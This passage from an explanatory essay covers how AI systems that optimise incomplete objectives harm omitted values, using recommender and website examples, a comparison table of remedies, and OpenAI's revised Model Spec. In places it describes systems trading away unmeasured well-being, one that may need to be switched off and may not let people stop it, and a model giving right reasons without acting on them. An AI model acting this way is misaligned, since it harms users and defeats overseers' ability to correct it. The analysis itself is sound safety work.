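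A third user likes films from Spain, Mexico and Colombia, but the system sorts films only by categories such as comedy or horror. For this user, the learner did no better than random choice, and in some versions it did worse. The researchers assumed that half the films in every category came from these countries, so the categories contained no information about what the user liked. Each click also led the system to show more of a category that now had one fewer film the user wanted.

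Zobel and colleagues conclude that a system can't discover such failures automatically. This holds for the user who clicks out of disappointment but is too strong for the user who likes films from three countries. That user clicks only on films they like, so an automatic comparison with random lists would show that the learning had achieved nothing. Builders can detect a failure only if they have at least one measure that the fault doesn't distort.

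### Comparing the responses

As a rough illustration, doing nothing in the website example leaves true utility at 17, and a complete objective would raise it to 20.

| What the system maximises | Final values | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and engagement | 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| Revenue, engagement and diversity | 5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0 | 17.3 |
| Revenue and engagement, with a minimum of 2 for the others | 6.78, 6.78, 2, 2 | 17.6 |
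| Revenue and engagement, plus the others at half weight because they have a 50% chance of mattering | 6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16 | 19.0 |
| Two attributes at a time, with one change of objective | 5.48, 4.47, 4.47, 5.48 | 19.9 |

The more successful responses also assume that people or the system know more, so the order of the rows is not a ranking for real projects.

**Listing more requirements** is the most straightforward response. Somebody has to think of each requirement, find a way to measure it and decide how much it counts. The main objection is that all the harm can fall on whatever is still missing. With diversity added to the objective, the website's total rises slightly, but the well-being of its community falls from 7 to 0. If well-being could fall without limit, then by the second theorem this single omission could outweigh everything gained.

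**Testing stated requirements separately** means setting a minimum for each one instead of adding them into a single score. Builders still need a measure for every requirement, but they don't have to decide exactly how much diversity a unit of revenue is worth. Even a low minimum prevented a net loss on the website. Stress tests apply this idea to the features a model relies on.

But no test covers a requirement that nobody has stated, and a test can have the same fault as the objective, as a test based on clicks would in the case of the disappointed film viewer. Builders who use test results to choose among many models also turn the tests into another target, so they have to keep some tests back or write new ones. Neth defends a similar practice in debates about machine intelligence. Critics can reasonably change their test after a machine passes it if the test was only ever a proxy for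 intelligence, though they are often accused of moving the goalposts.

**Revising the objective during use** has the best result in the table. The system first trades well-being for revenue, because well-being is high and revenue is low, and then trades diversity for engagement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating such trades leads to the best possible state, under some further assumptions about the shape of *U* and *C*. People have to choose the right pair each time, and the system has to leave the other attributes unchanged.

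They also studied a simpler version in which the system may change the omitted attributes. If it might destroy resources for almost no gain, the safest choice is to switch it off at once. If it wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, regularly revising the objective can guarantee improvement, though not the best result.

Neth objects that people who could measure every attribute, and how much each one currently matters, would hardly need a proxy. A less demanding version requires people only to notice when true utility starts to fall and stop the system then, but even this is difficult when harm appears late or has other causes. The system must also let people stop it, and Neth doesn't assume that it will.

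**A system kept uncertain about its objective** treats the written objective as evidence of what people want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that such a system may value human input, because an answer could improve its estimate of what people want. But it also works more slowly, asks more questions and does somewhat worse on the stated goals. On the website, revenue and engagement each end at 6.32 instead of 7.07.

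This works only if the system assigns enough probability to the right possibilities. If it gave diversity and well-being a 10 per cent chance of mattering, true utility would end at 15.5, below the starting value. It would have to give them at least a 23 per cent chance to avoid a loss. A system whose list of possibilities left out well-being would give it no weight and have no reason to ask about it. Uncertainty about the listed possibilities doesn't protect anything missing from the list, which is the point Fauriat made about error bars.

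### Reasons and judgement

**Teaching reasons and relying on judgement** is meant for situations that no list covers. OpenAI moved further in this direction on 29 October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models are taking more consequential actions and need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover.

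The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI removed much of the detailed style guidance and added advice on using earlier conversations and other context to work out what people want. It kept firm limits and an order of priority for conflicting instructions, so the model uses its judgement within those rules.

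In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the document warns against two opposite mistakes. One is to follow instructions only literally, which fails in cases nobody anticipated, as it did with the robot and the vase. The other is to decide privately what somebody "really" wants, which takes the decision away from them. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made.

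Mowshowitz broadly approves of the document but objects that its values often conflict, and that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious problem if OpenAI uses the examples in training. An example whose answer follows from several values doesn't show which value should take priority when they conflict, just as the original CoinRun levels could not show whether the coin or the right-hand wall was the goal. Examples in which the values support different answers would be more useful.

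Mowshowitz also regrets that users can now override the principle that models should control and communicate the side effects of their actions. Allowing this makes sense when the boxes contain urgent medical supplies, but it gives the vase's owner less protection if the user is somebody else.

A better description of good judgement does not by itself produce a model that has it. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully meet the new Spec and says it is exploring new training methods, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). In *Teaching Claude Why*, training that included reasons generalised better than training on test cases, which is some support for the approach. But the training still uses a limited set of examples, and a model could learn to give the right reasons without acting on them in unfamiliar situations.

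Judgement is also harder to test than obedience to a rule. A program can check whether an answer stays under 200 words, but a person or another model has to assess whether a model acted with care. If a reward model trained on people's preferences does this, its own shortcuts can affect the result. Builders therefore still need separate tests for the requirements they can state, even when a model has learned the reasons for them. For the other requirements, people will have to examine what the model did, even when its scores raise no concern.
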